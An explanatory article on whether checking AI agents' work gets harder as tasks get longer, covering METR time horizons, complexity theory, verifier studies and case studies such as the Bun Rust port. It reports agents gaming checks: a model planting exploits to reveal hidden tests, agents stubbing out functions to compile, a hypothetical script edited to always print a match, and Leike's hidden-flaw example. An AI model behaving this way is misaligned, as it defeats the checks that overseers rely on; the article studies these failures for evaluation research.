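# Does verifying AI agents' work get harder or easier as tasks get longer?

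## What counts as a long task, and what does it mean to verify one?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by using tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a code editor. It runs a command, reads the result, decides what to do next and repeats this, sometimes for days, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. A person or an automated system then has to verify the work, which means deciding whether the agent did it properly. People who study agents disagree about whether verification gets harder or easier as the work gets longer. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "long" and "harder to verify" each have several meanings, so a task can become longer or harder to verify in one sense while becoming shorter or easier to verify in another.

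### A database migration

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to move its customer and order records from an old database to a new one, and to rewrite the programs that read them. The payments tables on the same server belong to another team, so the company tells the agent to leave them alone. A competent database engineer from outside the company would need about 160 hours, or four working weeks, to do this. The agent runs nonstop for three days and then says it has finished.

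The agent's *trajectory* is the full record of those three days, with every thought, command and database response in order. The *artifact* is what the agent leaves behind, here the new database and the rewritten programs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, explains why the agent's closing announcement is weak evidence that the task succeeded: a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

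An *outcome check* looks only at the artifact or the final state. For the migration, an engineer might count the rows in both databases, run the same hundred queries against each and compare the answers. A *process check* looks at the steps in the trajectory. The two catch different faults, as three failures from a catalogue by Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, make plain:

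- An agent builds an early table without filtering out deleted records, and every later total that draws on the table comes out too high. Comparing queries would expose this.
- An agent drops the backup before the data transfer has finished. If the transfer then happens to succeed, the final state is spotless, and only the trajectory shows that the company spent some hours one crash away from losing its data.
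- A user says never to touch the payments schema (the layout of the payments tables), and much later the agent proposes a cleanup that would drop an index on them. Had it gone ahead, that would have been a *side effect*, a change the task did not ask for. The missing index would show in the final state, but an engineer comparing customers and orders has no reason to look there.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) puts the same distinction in symbols. It defines a task's *specification*, the statement of what the work must satisfy, as S = (G, I, A, B), where G is the condition that the final state must meet, I is the set of conditions that the agent must preserve, A is the set of actions it may take and B is its budget. A trajectory is a sequence of states, actions and observations that ends in a state x_T after T actions. The agent completes the task if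 G holds in x_T. For policy-compliant completion, every action must also lie in A, and the conditions in I must hold wherever they apply. Completion therefore depends only on the final state, however long the task is, while compliance also depends on each of the T actions. How fast verification grows with length depends a good deal on which of the two needs to be verified.

A *verifier* is whatever determines whether the agent did the task correctly. Anthropic sorts verifiers into code, AI models and people. A test suite is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject valid work that does not match the expected pattern. Human experts are the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive. An *AI judge* is a language model used as a verifier. It can handle open-ended work, but its verdicts vary between runs and have to be calibrated against human verdicts.

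All of them depend on the specification, and written specifications tend to leave out part of what the user wants. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed an evaluation as written on a flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the policy, although its solution was better for the customer. An agent can also satisfy the check without doing the intended task, which is called *reward hacking*. For instance, it could edit the migration's comparison script to always print a match.

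### Task length and the time horizon

*Task length* means how long a skilled person would need to complete a task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, popularized the measure. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used task length to put weak and strong models on one scale. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from software work. The shortest take about a second. One 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data between two formats, inferring the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool that simulates trades run 30 times as fast.

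Skilled people spent a total of 2,529 hours attempting most of these tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so two hours and eight hours average to four rather than five. David Rein, a co-author, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that some people take far longer than others, and their times would dominate a plain average. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated the lengths of those tasks.

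Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues counted every run as a success or a failure (where a task has a continuous score, they set a threshold at human performance) and fitted this curve:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the task's length and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The fit gives each agent two numbers, h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, called the *50% time horizon*. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five implies a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms, and an agent with that β would succeed on roughly 35% of tasks twice as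 long as its 50% horizon and 12% of tasks ten times as long.

The human times are the weak part of the measurement. METR's testers were skilled but new to each project, and when METR tried the method on repairs to its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the migration showed the same gap, the company's own engineer would finish the outsider's 160 hours of work in 9 to 32 hours. The human times also leave out failed attempts. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for these in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the horizons were 28 to 47% longer, but the speed at which they double changed by less than 10% in every variant. Difficulty also does not rise evenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes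 between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily.

For verification, the choice of tasks is a bigger limitation than any of these. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can evaluate. Rein says that METR concentrated on software partly because formal checks on the output are easier there. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from the messier work of real jobs. He is right about the bias, and it means that a time horizon describes which tasks agents can finish when the results are easy to check. It doesn't show how hard checking would be on other tasks.

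Even on those tasks the verifier can fail. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual inspection, and several people then review the runs flagged. About a thousand runs should in theory take a day, but the whole evaluation, including restarts, repairs and that review, takes at least one or two weeks.

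Errors in the checks also limit how much reliability anyone can measure. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task length. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

METR has begun to add tasks that a program cannot score. In May 2026 it warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs themselves and judged none of them useful.

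### Running time, steps and tokens

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long an agent works alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A large amount of work also doesn't necessarily make a task long. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. If the migration consisted of 160 unrelated tables, each an hour's work, it would be 160 short tasks. It is one long task because the order records refer to the customer records, the programs depend on both, and a repair in one place brings up a problem in another.

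The agent's own activity can be measured in steps, tool calls, tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), clock time, or changes to outside systems. These units can give very different lengths for the same run. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes and achieved nothing. It made only two changes to outside systems, the renamed account and the misdirected message, and a verifier needs to find both.

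Much of the length of such a run comes from failed attempts. According to the same paper, repeated failures can turn a task that requires 20 operations into a run of 80. Wang, Bai and colleagues therefore define a task's *intrinsic horizon* as the smallest number of actions in which an optimal agent could complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight, however many actions a given agent takes. If an agent takes 50 actions on a simple task because one part of it keeps failing, the trajectory is long but the task is still short.

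A process check reviews the agent's trajectory, so it takes longer when the agent takes more steps. An outcome check examines only the finished artifact, whose size doesn't depend on how many steps the agent took. If a clumsier agent did the same migration, auditing its steps would take longer, but testing the result would not.

### Three meanings of "harder to verify"

*The total effort of checking rises.* An engineer might spend an hour checking one migration and a day checking a bigger one. Few people would dispute that this tends to happen, and it matters most to anyone with a fixed number of reviewers and a growing amount of work.

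*The effort of checking rises relative to doing the work.* Spending a day checking a month of work takes a smaller share of the time than spending an hour checking a morning's work. That share determines whether delegation is worthwhile, but it depends on whether the checking is compared with a person's time or the agent's. Twenty hours of checking is an eighth of the outside engineer's 160 hours, but more than a quarter of the agent's 72-hour run, so a reviewer can fall behind the agent while still saving the company most of an engineer's month.

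*The verifier errs more often on a fixed budget.* Suppose the company allows one hour of review per job, whatever the size. Review time then stays constant, and any added difficulty leads the reviewer to miss more faults or reject more good work. This is the most dangerous of the three in practice, because the hours on the timesheet don't change.

Verification can easily get harder by one measure and easier by another. If checking time grows with task length, but more slowly than the time needed to do the work, then longer tasks take more time to check, but checking takes up a smaller share of the work time. A reviewer given only an hour still does a worse job on the longer tasks.

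### A simple model of checking time

A formula makes this concrete. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers:

V = c × H^a

In the formula V = c × H^a, H is the task's length in hours and V is the time, also in hours, that a given verifier needs to check the result to a given standard. The constant c is the checking time for a one-hour task. Doubling a task's length multiplies its checking time by 2^a, so checking time rises with length whenever a is above 0. Checking time as a share of task length, V/H = c × H^(a−1), falls as tasks get longer if a is below 1 and rises if a is above 1.

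Suppose an 8-hour task takes one hour to check, or 12.5% of the task's length. The 160-hour migration is twenty times as long, so checking it takes 20^a hours.

| Exponent a | Time to check 160 hours of work | Share of the work | Part of the check that fits into one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 4.5 hours | 3% | 22% |
| 1 | 20 hours | 12.5% | 5% |
| 1.3 | 49 hours | 31% | 2% |

In the top row, checking takes more than four times as long as it did for the 8-hour task, but less than a quarter as much time per hour of work. That row could therefore be described as verification getting either harder or easier with length. In the bottom row both measures rise, although checking would take as long as the work itself only when the task reached about 8,200 hours, or about four working years.

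Much of the dispute over long tasks is about the exponent a, which may not have a single value. Task length only partly predicts whether agents succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own that October, but the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for inference and serving stacks (the software that runs finished models). The effort needed to check the work could easily vary as much between kinds of task.

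The exponent a can vary within one job. Running a script that compares rows in two databases takes a person little more effort for a billion rows than for a thousand, so a is close to zero for that part of the migration. The time it takes to read the trajectory grows in proportion to its length, so a is near 1. The effort of looking for harmful interactions between changes could grow faster, because twice as many changes make about four times as many pairs. If a verifier had to consider every pair, a would be near 2.

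When checking a task involves several kinds of work, the kind whose time grows with the largest exponent eventually takes up most of the total, even if it starts very small. Suppose an 8-hour task takes 60 minutes to check, with 55 minutes spent on work that has an exponent of 0.5 and 5 minutes on tracing interactions, which has an exponent of 2. For a 160-hour task, the first kind of work takes about 4 hours and tracing interactions takes 33. A team that had only timed its reviews of one-day tasks could predict very little of this increase.

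## Is checking work easier than doing it, and does length matter?

The exponent a in the formula V = c × H^a determines how fast checking time grows with task length. People who expect it to be low often cite computer science problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. Some long agent tasks are like these problems and others aren't, and the mathematics helps to tell which are.

### Sudoku, factoring and NP

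A completed sudoku has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and each of these 27 groups must contain the digits 1 to 9 once. A person checks the grid by going through the 27 groups. This check is the same whether the solver took ten minutes or spent a week on wrong guesses, because the wrong guesses don't appear in the finished grid.

Finding a number's prime factors can take far more work than checking them. To find the two primes whose product is 8,051, a person can try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and will succeed on the 23rd prime, 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Adding two digits to the product makes this kind of search almost ten times as long, whereas the work of long multiplication grows only with the square of the number of digits. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, using about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, but nobody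 has published a way for an ordinary computer to recover well-chosen primes of that size from their product in a practical time.

Computer scientists call a solution that a verifier can check in this way a *certificate*. Lecture slides from Stanford define a verifier as a program V that always stops, and that accepts the pair (w, c) for some certificate c exactly when the answer to the question w is "yes". The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions that have a verifier with a polynomial running time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of w. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP (for grids of any size), because a correctly filled-in grid proves that the answer is yes. If the verifier rejects a grid, the puzzle may have no solution, or the solver may have made a mistake.

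Under this definition, the verifier's running time depends on the size of the question and the certificate, not on how long the solver searched. If a month of work produces a certificate as short as a pair of factors, then a is close to zero.

### What P ≠ NP would and would not imply

The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some questions in NP lie outside P. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a paper on language models' factual knowledge, therefore overstates the case when it calls solutions to many problems "provably harder" to generate than to check. If the conjecture is true, some families of problems have solutions that are quick to check, but no method can solve every problem in the family quickly.

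The conjecture concerns the hardest cases in a family of problems, so even if true, it wouldn't show that any particular case was hard to solve. "Polynomial" also covers running times that are too long to be practical, such as n^100.

More importantly, a task may not be in NP. Suppose a courier firm asks an agent for a delivery route shorter than 1,000 km. Anyone can check the route by adding up the distances. If the firm asks for the shortest possible route, the answer is still a list of stops, but adding up the distances is no longer enough, because the check must also show that no other route is shorter. Questions where "yes" means no solution exists form a class called co-NP, and computer scientists generally doubt that they all have short certificates. Much of what a client wants from long work has a similar form. The database migration, for example, should leave no security holes and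 no queries that return wrong totals.

Some tasks also lack an agreed standard. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that when human judges disagree about which answers are acceptable, no verifier that gives a fixed verdict on each answer can be perfectly accurate. Judges can disagree as easily about a product design that took an hour as about one that took a month.

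### Wei's asymmetry of verification

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), applied the idea to everyday tasks. He writes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. Other tasks are about as hard to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. For some tasks, checking a proposed answer takes far longer than coming up with it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A person can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but testing its benefits would take years.

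Wei names five conditions that make a task easy to verify:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A verifier can check a solution in seconds.
3. It can check many solutions at once.
4. Its verdicts follow the real quality of the solutions closely.
5. It can rank solutions by quality as well as pass or fail them.

He offers these as conditions for training AI on a task, and predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. The length of the work is not one of the conditions, but long work can make them harder to meet. The Instagram example fails the fourth. A layperson who posts a photo can see that it appears, but can't tell whether strangers can open private accounts or whether the site could handle a million more users.

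Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier, for instance if somebody writes an answer key or tests beforehand. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much a key helps on competition mathematics in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A model with 1.7 billion parameters that compared answers with the key agreed almost perfectly with the true grades (0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A model with 671 billion parameters reached only 0.72 without the key. But somebody has to solve the problem to write the key, and a client who delegates a month of new work usually has no solution to compare it with.

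In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) counted the tool calls that three models made when searching the web to answer questions and to check proposed answers. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find, GLM-4.5 made an average of 75.3 calls to answer and 18.0 to check. On GAIA, which needed less searching, it made 17.4 calls to answer and 10.6 to check. BrowseComp took over four times as many calls as GAIA to answer but only 1.7 times as many to check, which corresponds to an exponent a of about 0.36. The same calculation gives 0.30 and 0.44 for the other two models.

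Two sets of questions are too few to establish a trend, and tool calls are not equivalent to human hours. BrowseComp questions are also unusually easy to check. The answer to one is a 1992 video game, and the question lists facts about other games in its series, so a verifier with a candidate answer can look up each fact in turn. For work of that kind, the effort of checking does seem to grow much more slowly than the effort of solving.

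### Wentworth and Christiano

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that such examples come from a biased sample, because NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that P ≠ NP only supports the claim that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy. His counterexample is writing a computer program that halts, or eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

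Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments by comparing Wentworth's request to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a twelve-inch pile is easy, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes precise instruments and a philosophical position on what "tall" means. A customer who receives such a pile can ask for a taller one, just as a customer who receives a baffling program can keep sending it back until it obviously halts. Christiano thinks everyday experience is a better guide to delegation. His examples are that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

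Wentworth answered that the difficulty comes from adversaries. A verifier has to work on every input someone might submit, including inputs designed to fool it, and a customer who has been fooled won't notice any borderline work to send back. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If reviewers faced the death penalty for missing an error, he expects almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a fault.

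Christiano and Wentworth came closest to a factual disagreement over software security. Christiano granted that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, because a defender has to look everywhere for a flaw that an attacker could have hidden anywhere. But he said that confirming a flaw is fairly easy once someone points it out, and that AI systems can point flaws out. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that people struggle to confirm even after it has been explained. Wentworth said that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common. Christiano disagreed, because anyone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by attacking the system.

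Christiano has the stronger argument about confirming faults. But as another commenter pointed out, an AI that keeps naming faults for people to fix never gives them grounds to believe that none are left. For that, the client needs positive evidence, which can be much easier for the producer to supply than for the client to find. A further comment gives the example of multiplying two large primes, which anyone can do. Someone who receives only the product may find it infeasible to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, but the check is quick if the producer attaches the factors. Clients can often insist on similar evidence by refusing work that arrives without tests or an explanation.

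### Which examples survive weeks of work

Asking the agent to "make it taller" still works if the client can see that the work is borderline. The agent in the migration example runs for three days, so sending its work back for simpler code and more tests takes little human time. But an engineer who never looked at the payments tables has no reason to send anything back. The second version will also need a new check.

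Reviewing a paper takes far less time than writing one and gives a useful signal about its quality, but this is much weaker than verifying the work. Jan Leike, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), estimates that a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS takes over 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total, or roughly 1% of the writing time. In an experiment, separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Leike calls this "an incredibly high agreement rate" for so little effort, but it is less impressive given that two committees that each accepted a random quarter of papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the accepted papers are correct.

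As software projects get longer, people can still easily judge whether the functions they try are useful, but there are usually more functions to try. Confirming a flaw usually stays easy too, unless the demonstration is also long. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) accepted that proving a bug may take a complicated test case, which then needs checking too.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on delegating research to agents, argues that the tasks most worth delegating are the hardest to verify, and that verifying them gets harder as they get more complex. A reviewer has to reconstruct the agent's reasoning, whereas someone who does the work gains that understanding along the way. This applies to a statistical analysis, where the conclusion depends on each choice behind it, but not to a sudoku, where the grid can be checked without the solver's reasoning.

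### Leike's case for evaluation

Leike, who was then at OpenAI, treated the ease of evaluation as a foundation for overseeing AI. If judging work is easier than producing it, people can train and supervise systems that are better than they are at the task. In Leike's examples, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play, and a company spends far less effort evaluating its employees than they spend on their jobs. Bad products flood the market when buyers can't evaluate them, as with nutritional supplements.

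He also named two exceptions that matter for agents. A malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. And if reviewers suspect that code is dangerous, they can't run it to see what happens, so rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

In the 2023 talk, Leike drew a graph in which AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve, while the difficulty that people can reliably evaluate "doesn't scale with AI progress". This is consistent with his claim that evaluating work is easier than doing it. A reviewer may be able to judge work far harder than any she could produce, but agents that keep improving will eventually pass that limit too. His example was a model that writes an entire codebase with subtle bugs. He proposed having a second model point out possible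 bugs for people to confirm, and then having further models help check the second (debate between models is a related idea). He called knowing when to trust these assistants a core open problem.

### Two measurements

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models check difficult mathematics. The researchers collected 80 problems from ten recent competitions and had three leading models of 2025 write solutions in numbered steps. They kept 200 solutions, most of them to open-ended problems such as proofs. Human experts marked all 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, and accepted 58%.

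Each of the three models then judged its own solutions. On nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving. Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving. However, the two shares would be equal even for a model that approved every step without reading it, because it would be right about exactly the steps it had solved correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 approved most of the steps it judged, which explains much of its result.

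A better measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct steps a verifier accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects. A verifier that accepts every step scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5% across all the solutions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.6% and Llama-3.3-70B scored 54.3%. The weakest verifiers accepted nearly everything, while the strongest could clearly check proofs. These scores don't show how much easier checking was than solving.

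The experts spent over 500 hours marking the solutions, including several rounds of review, or at least two and a half hours per solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro took at most about 15 minutes to write one. Checking a solution to a high standard therefore took at least ten times as long as the model took to write it.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used 37 models and nine sets of problems to measure how much more accurate a model's answers became if it kept trying until a verifier accepted one. Accuracy rose more on mathematical and logical problems such as sudoku than on questions of factual recall, as the theory would suggest, because a sudoku solution can be checked from the grid alone, while checking a fact takes outside knowledge. Models gained least from checking their own answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026)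 adds that training a model to produce better answers doesn't improve its ability to check them by as much. Agents could therefore get better at long tasks without getting equally better at verifying them.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that verifiers caught a far smaller share of solvers' errors as the solvers got stronger. They tested 15 models, each as both solver and verifier, on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 problems in general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Every model answered every problem 64 times, and the verifiers judged a sample of right and wrong answers without seeing the answer key. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared solvers on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the stronger models'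 errors don't simply come from a harder set of problems.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in the kind of error. Weak models contradict themselves or make mistakes that are easy to see, whereas strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and reason consistently from it. Better verifiers helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% as verifiers improved.

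All of these models are old, and their answers were short compared with an agent's run, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The pattern still matters for long tasks, because an agent that can finish a month-long task is almost by definition a strong solver. Its remaining errors may be hard to find because the agent is good, even if the task's length doesn't make them any harder to find.

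### What the theory predicts about length

Checking should stay easy, however long the work took, if the specification is short and complete and the output includes the evidence needed to check it. A pair of factors of a given number meets both conditions, as does a mathematical proof that a computer can check, provided that the theorem is the one the client wanted.

Completeness is the easier condition to overlook. Suppose an agent spends the equivalent of 160 human hours finding database settings that bring a standard set of queries under 50 milliseconds. The result is a 30-line file, and running the queries takes a minute. But the agent may have sped up the queries by turning off the feature that saves each order to disk before confirming it, so that a crash would lose orders. The one-minute check is sound only if somebody wrote down the requirement that orders survive a crash. AI models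 can't yet be relied on to supply missing requirements, since *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that they leave out acceptable answers when asked to list them all, though they find it easier to judge a single candidate.

The migration also takes 160 hours, and counting its rows is almost as quick as running those queries. Showing that none of the rewritten programs will ever return a wrong total takes far longer, because the database contains no certificate for that claim and the engineer has to look for failures. The two tasks are equally long, but the migration takes much longer to check. A longer task is harder to check if the extra hours add requirements or unsupported claims, but not if they go into a longer search for the same 30 lines, which still take a minute to check.

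## Can a long software project be checked by its finished code?

Some long jobs begin with almost all of their requirements settled. The best example so far is the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it. The agents took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

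### An old program as the specification

Sumner wanted to move Bun from Zig to Rust because it kept crashing and leaking memory, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause this. Nearly everything else was supposed to stay the same, so for most inputs the right behavior was whatever the Zig version did. The Zig version therefore served as the specification, so nobody had to write one, and it covered details that a written one would have missed.

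Nobody can compare two programs on every possible input, so Sumner relied on Bun's existing tests. On one version of Linux, there were 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. They were written in TypeScript and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so they worked on both versions of Bun.

The old code provided a second check. The agents translated each of the 1,448 Zig files into a matching Rust file. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the translator's reasoning. Each review covered only a small piece of work, however large the project was.

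At first none of the code worked, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. When Sumner told the agents to get everything to compile, they replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins. These compiled but didn't do what the functions were supposed to do, so he had to change the instructions to stop the agents from using them. Once the tests could run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the new code.

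Even if he had watched the agents around the clock until the merge, he would have spent 264 hours supervising them, less than 5% of the roughly 6,000 hours in three working years. Bun is therefore strong evidence that checking can take a small share of the work, at least when a good reference exists.

The checks before the merge were incomplete, though. The port added about a million lines, and someone reading 500 lines an hour would need a working year to finish. Sumner read many of them next to the Zig originals, but mostly he checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. After the merge, his team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. They also fed 100 billion generated inputs to the parts of Bun that read files, which led to around 15 proposed fixes.

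By July the team had fixed all 19 known regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. One came from a line of code that ran in the builds that developers use for debugging but was missing from the release builds, which broke live reloading in some web projects. Another came from a placeholder number left in the translated code. It cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit. A test would have needed hundreds of thousands of file names to catch it.

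Nineteen known faults is a small number for a program this size, but there may be others that nobody has found. The Zig version was checked with the same test suite and still contained at least 128 bugs that the Rust version fixes. Heavy use provides some reassurance. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to the port in June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found 563 Rust file names in his own copy of Claude Code, which confirms that people are running the new code but doesn't show that it is correct.

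### A compiler with another compiler to compare it with

A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. In two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line program that can build a working copy of Linux.

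The agents had no old code to translate, but C already had large public test suites and a trusted compiler, GCC. Nicholas Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. He writes that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. New features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting such changes.

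The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was harder to check than a test suite because it either worked or didn't, and all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug. Carlini therefore divided the check into many smaller ones, using GCC as a reference compiler. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handled the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled by the new compiler, and the agents could narrow it down by giving some of those files back to GCC.

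This still missed some pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, and finding them took another round of searching. The work of checking pairs can grow with the square of a project's size.

The finished compiler passes 99% of the tests in most suites, but it falls short of the optimizing compiler with no dependencies that Carlini had asked for. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimizations turned off. It also relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage was too large. Tests of whether compiled programs give the right answers wouldn't reveal either problem. Carlini warns that "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done".

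An outsider who wants to know how good the compiler is therefore needs an expert's judgment as well as the pass rate. Chris Lattner, whose projects include the widely used compilers LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), and Willison (2026) describes him as generally impressed. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide by a reviewer of such tasks, notes that tests of agents on projects this large depend on the credibility of whoever reviews the result, and gives Carlini's compiler as its example.

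### What maintainers reject

Most software changes don't have a million checks and a finished program to copy. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automatic tests with a full review on 18 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each issue. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 issues and judged that none could go into the project without changes.

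Only four of those 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing attempt, about a third of the time needed to do the work from scratch. The tests were therefore useful evidence that the main function worked, but they measured only part of what these projects require.

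A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used real maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. An agent succeeds on this benchmark of 500 issues from open-source projects if its change passes tests taken from the project. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from AI.

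The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI-written changes by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code and some didn't fix the issue.

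Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by tests and about 8 minutes when graded by maintainers. METR warns that both figures are unstable because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths. It also doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, since each had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors normally get comments and revise.

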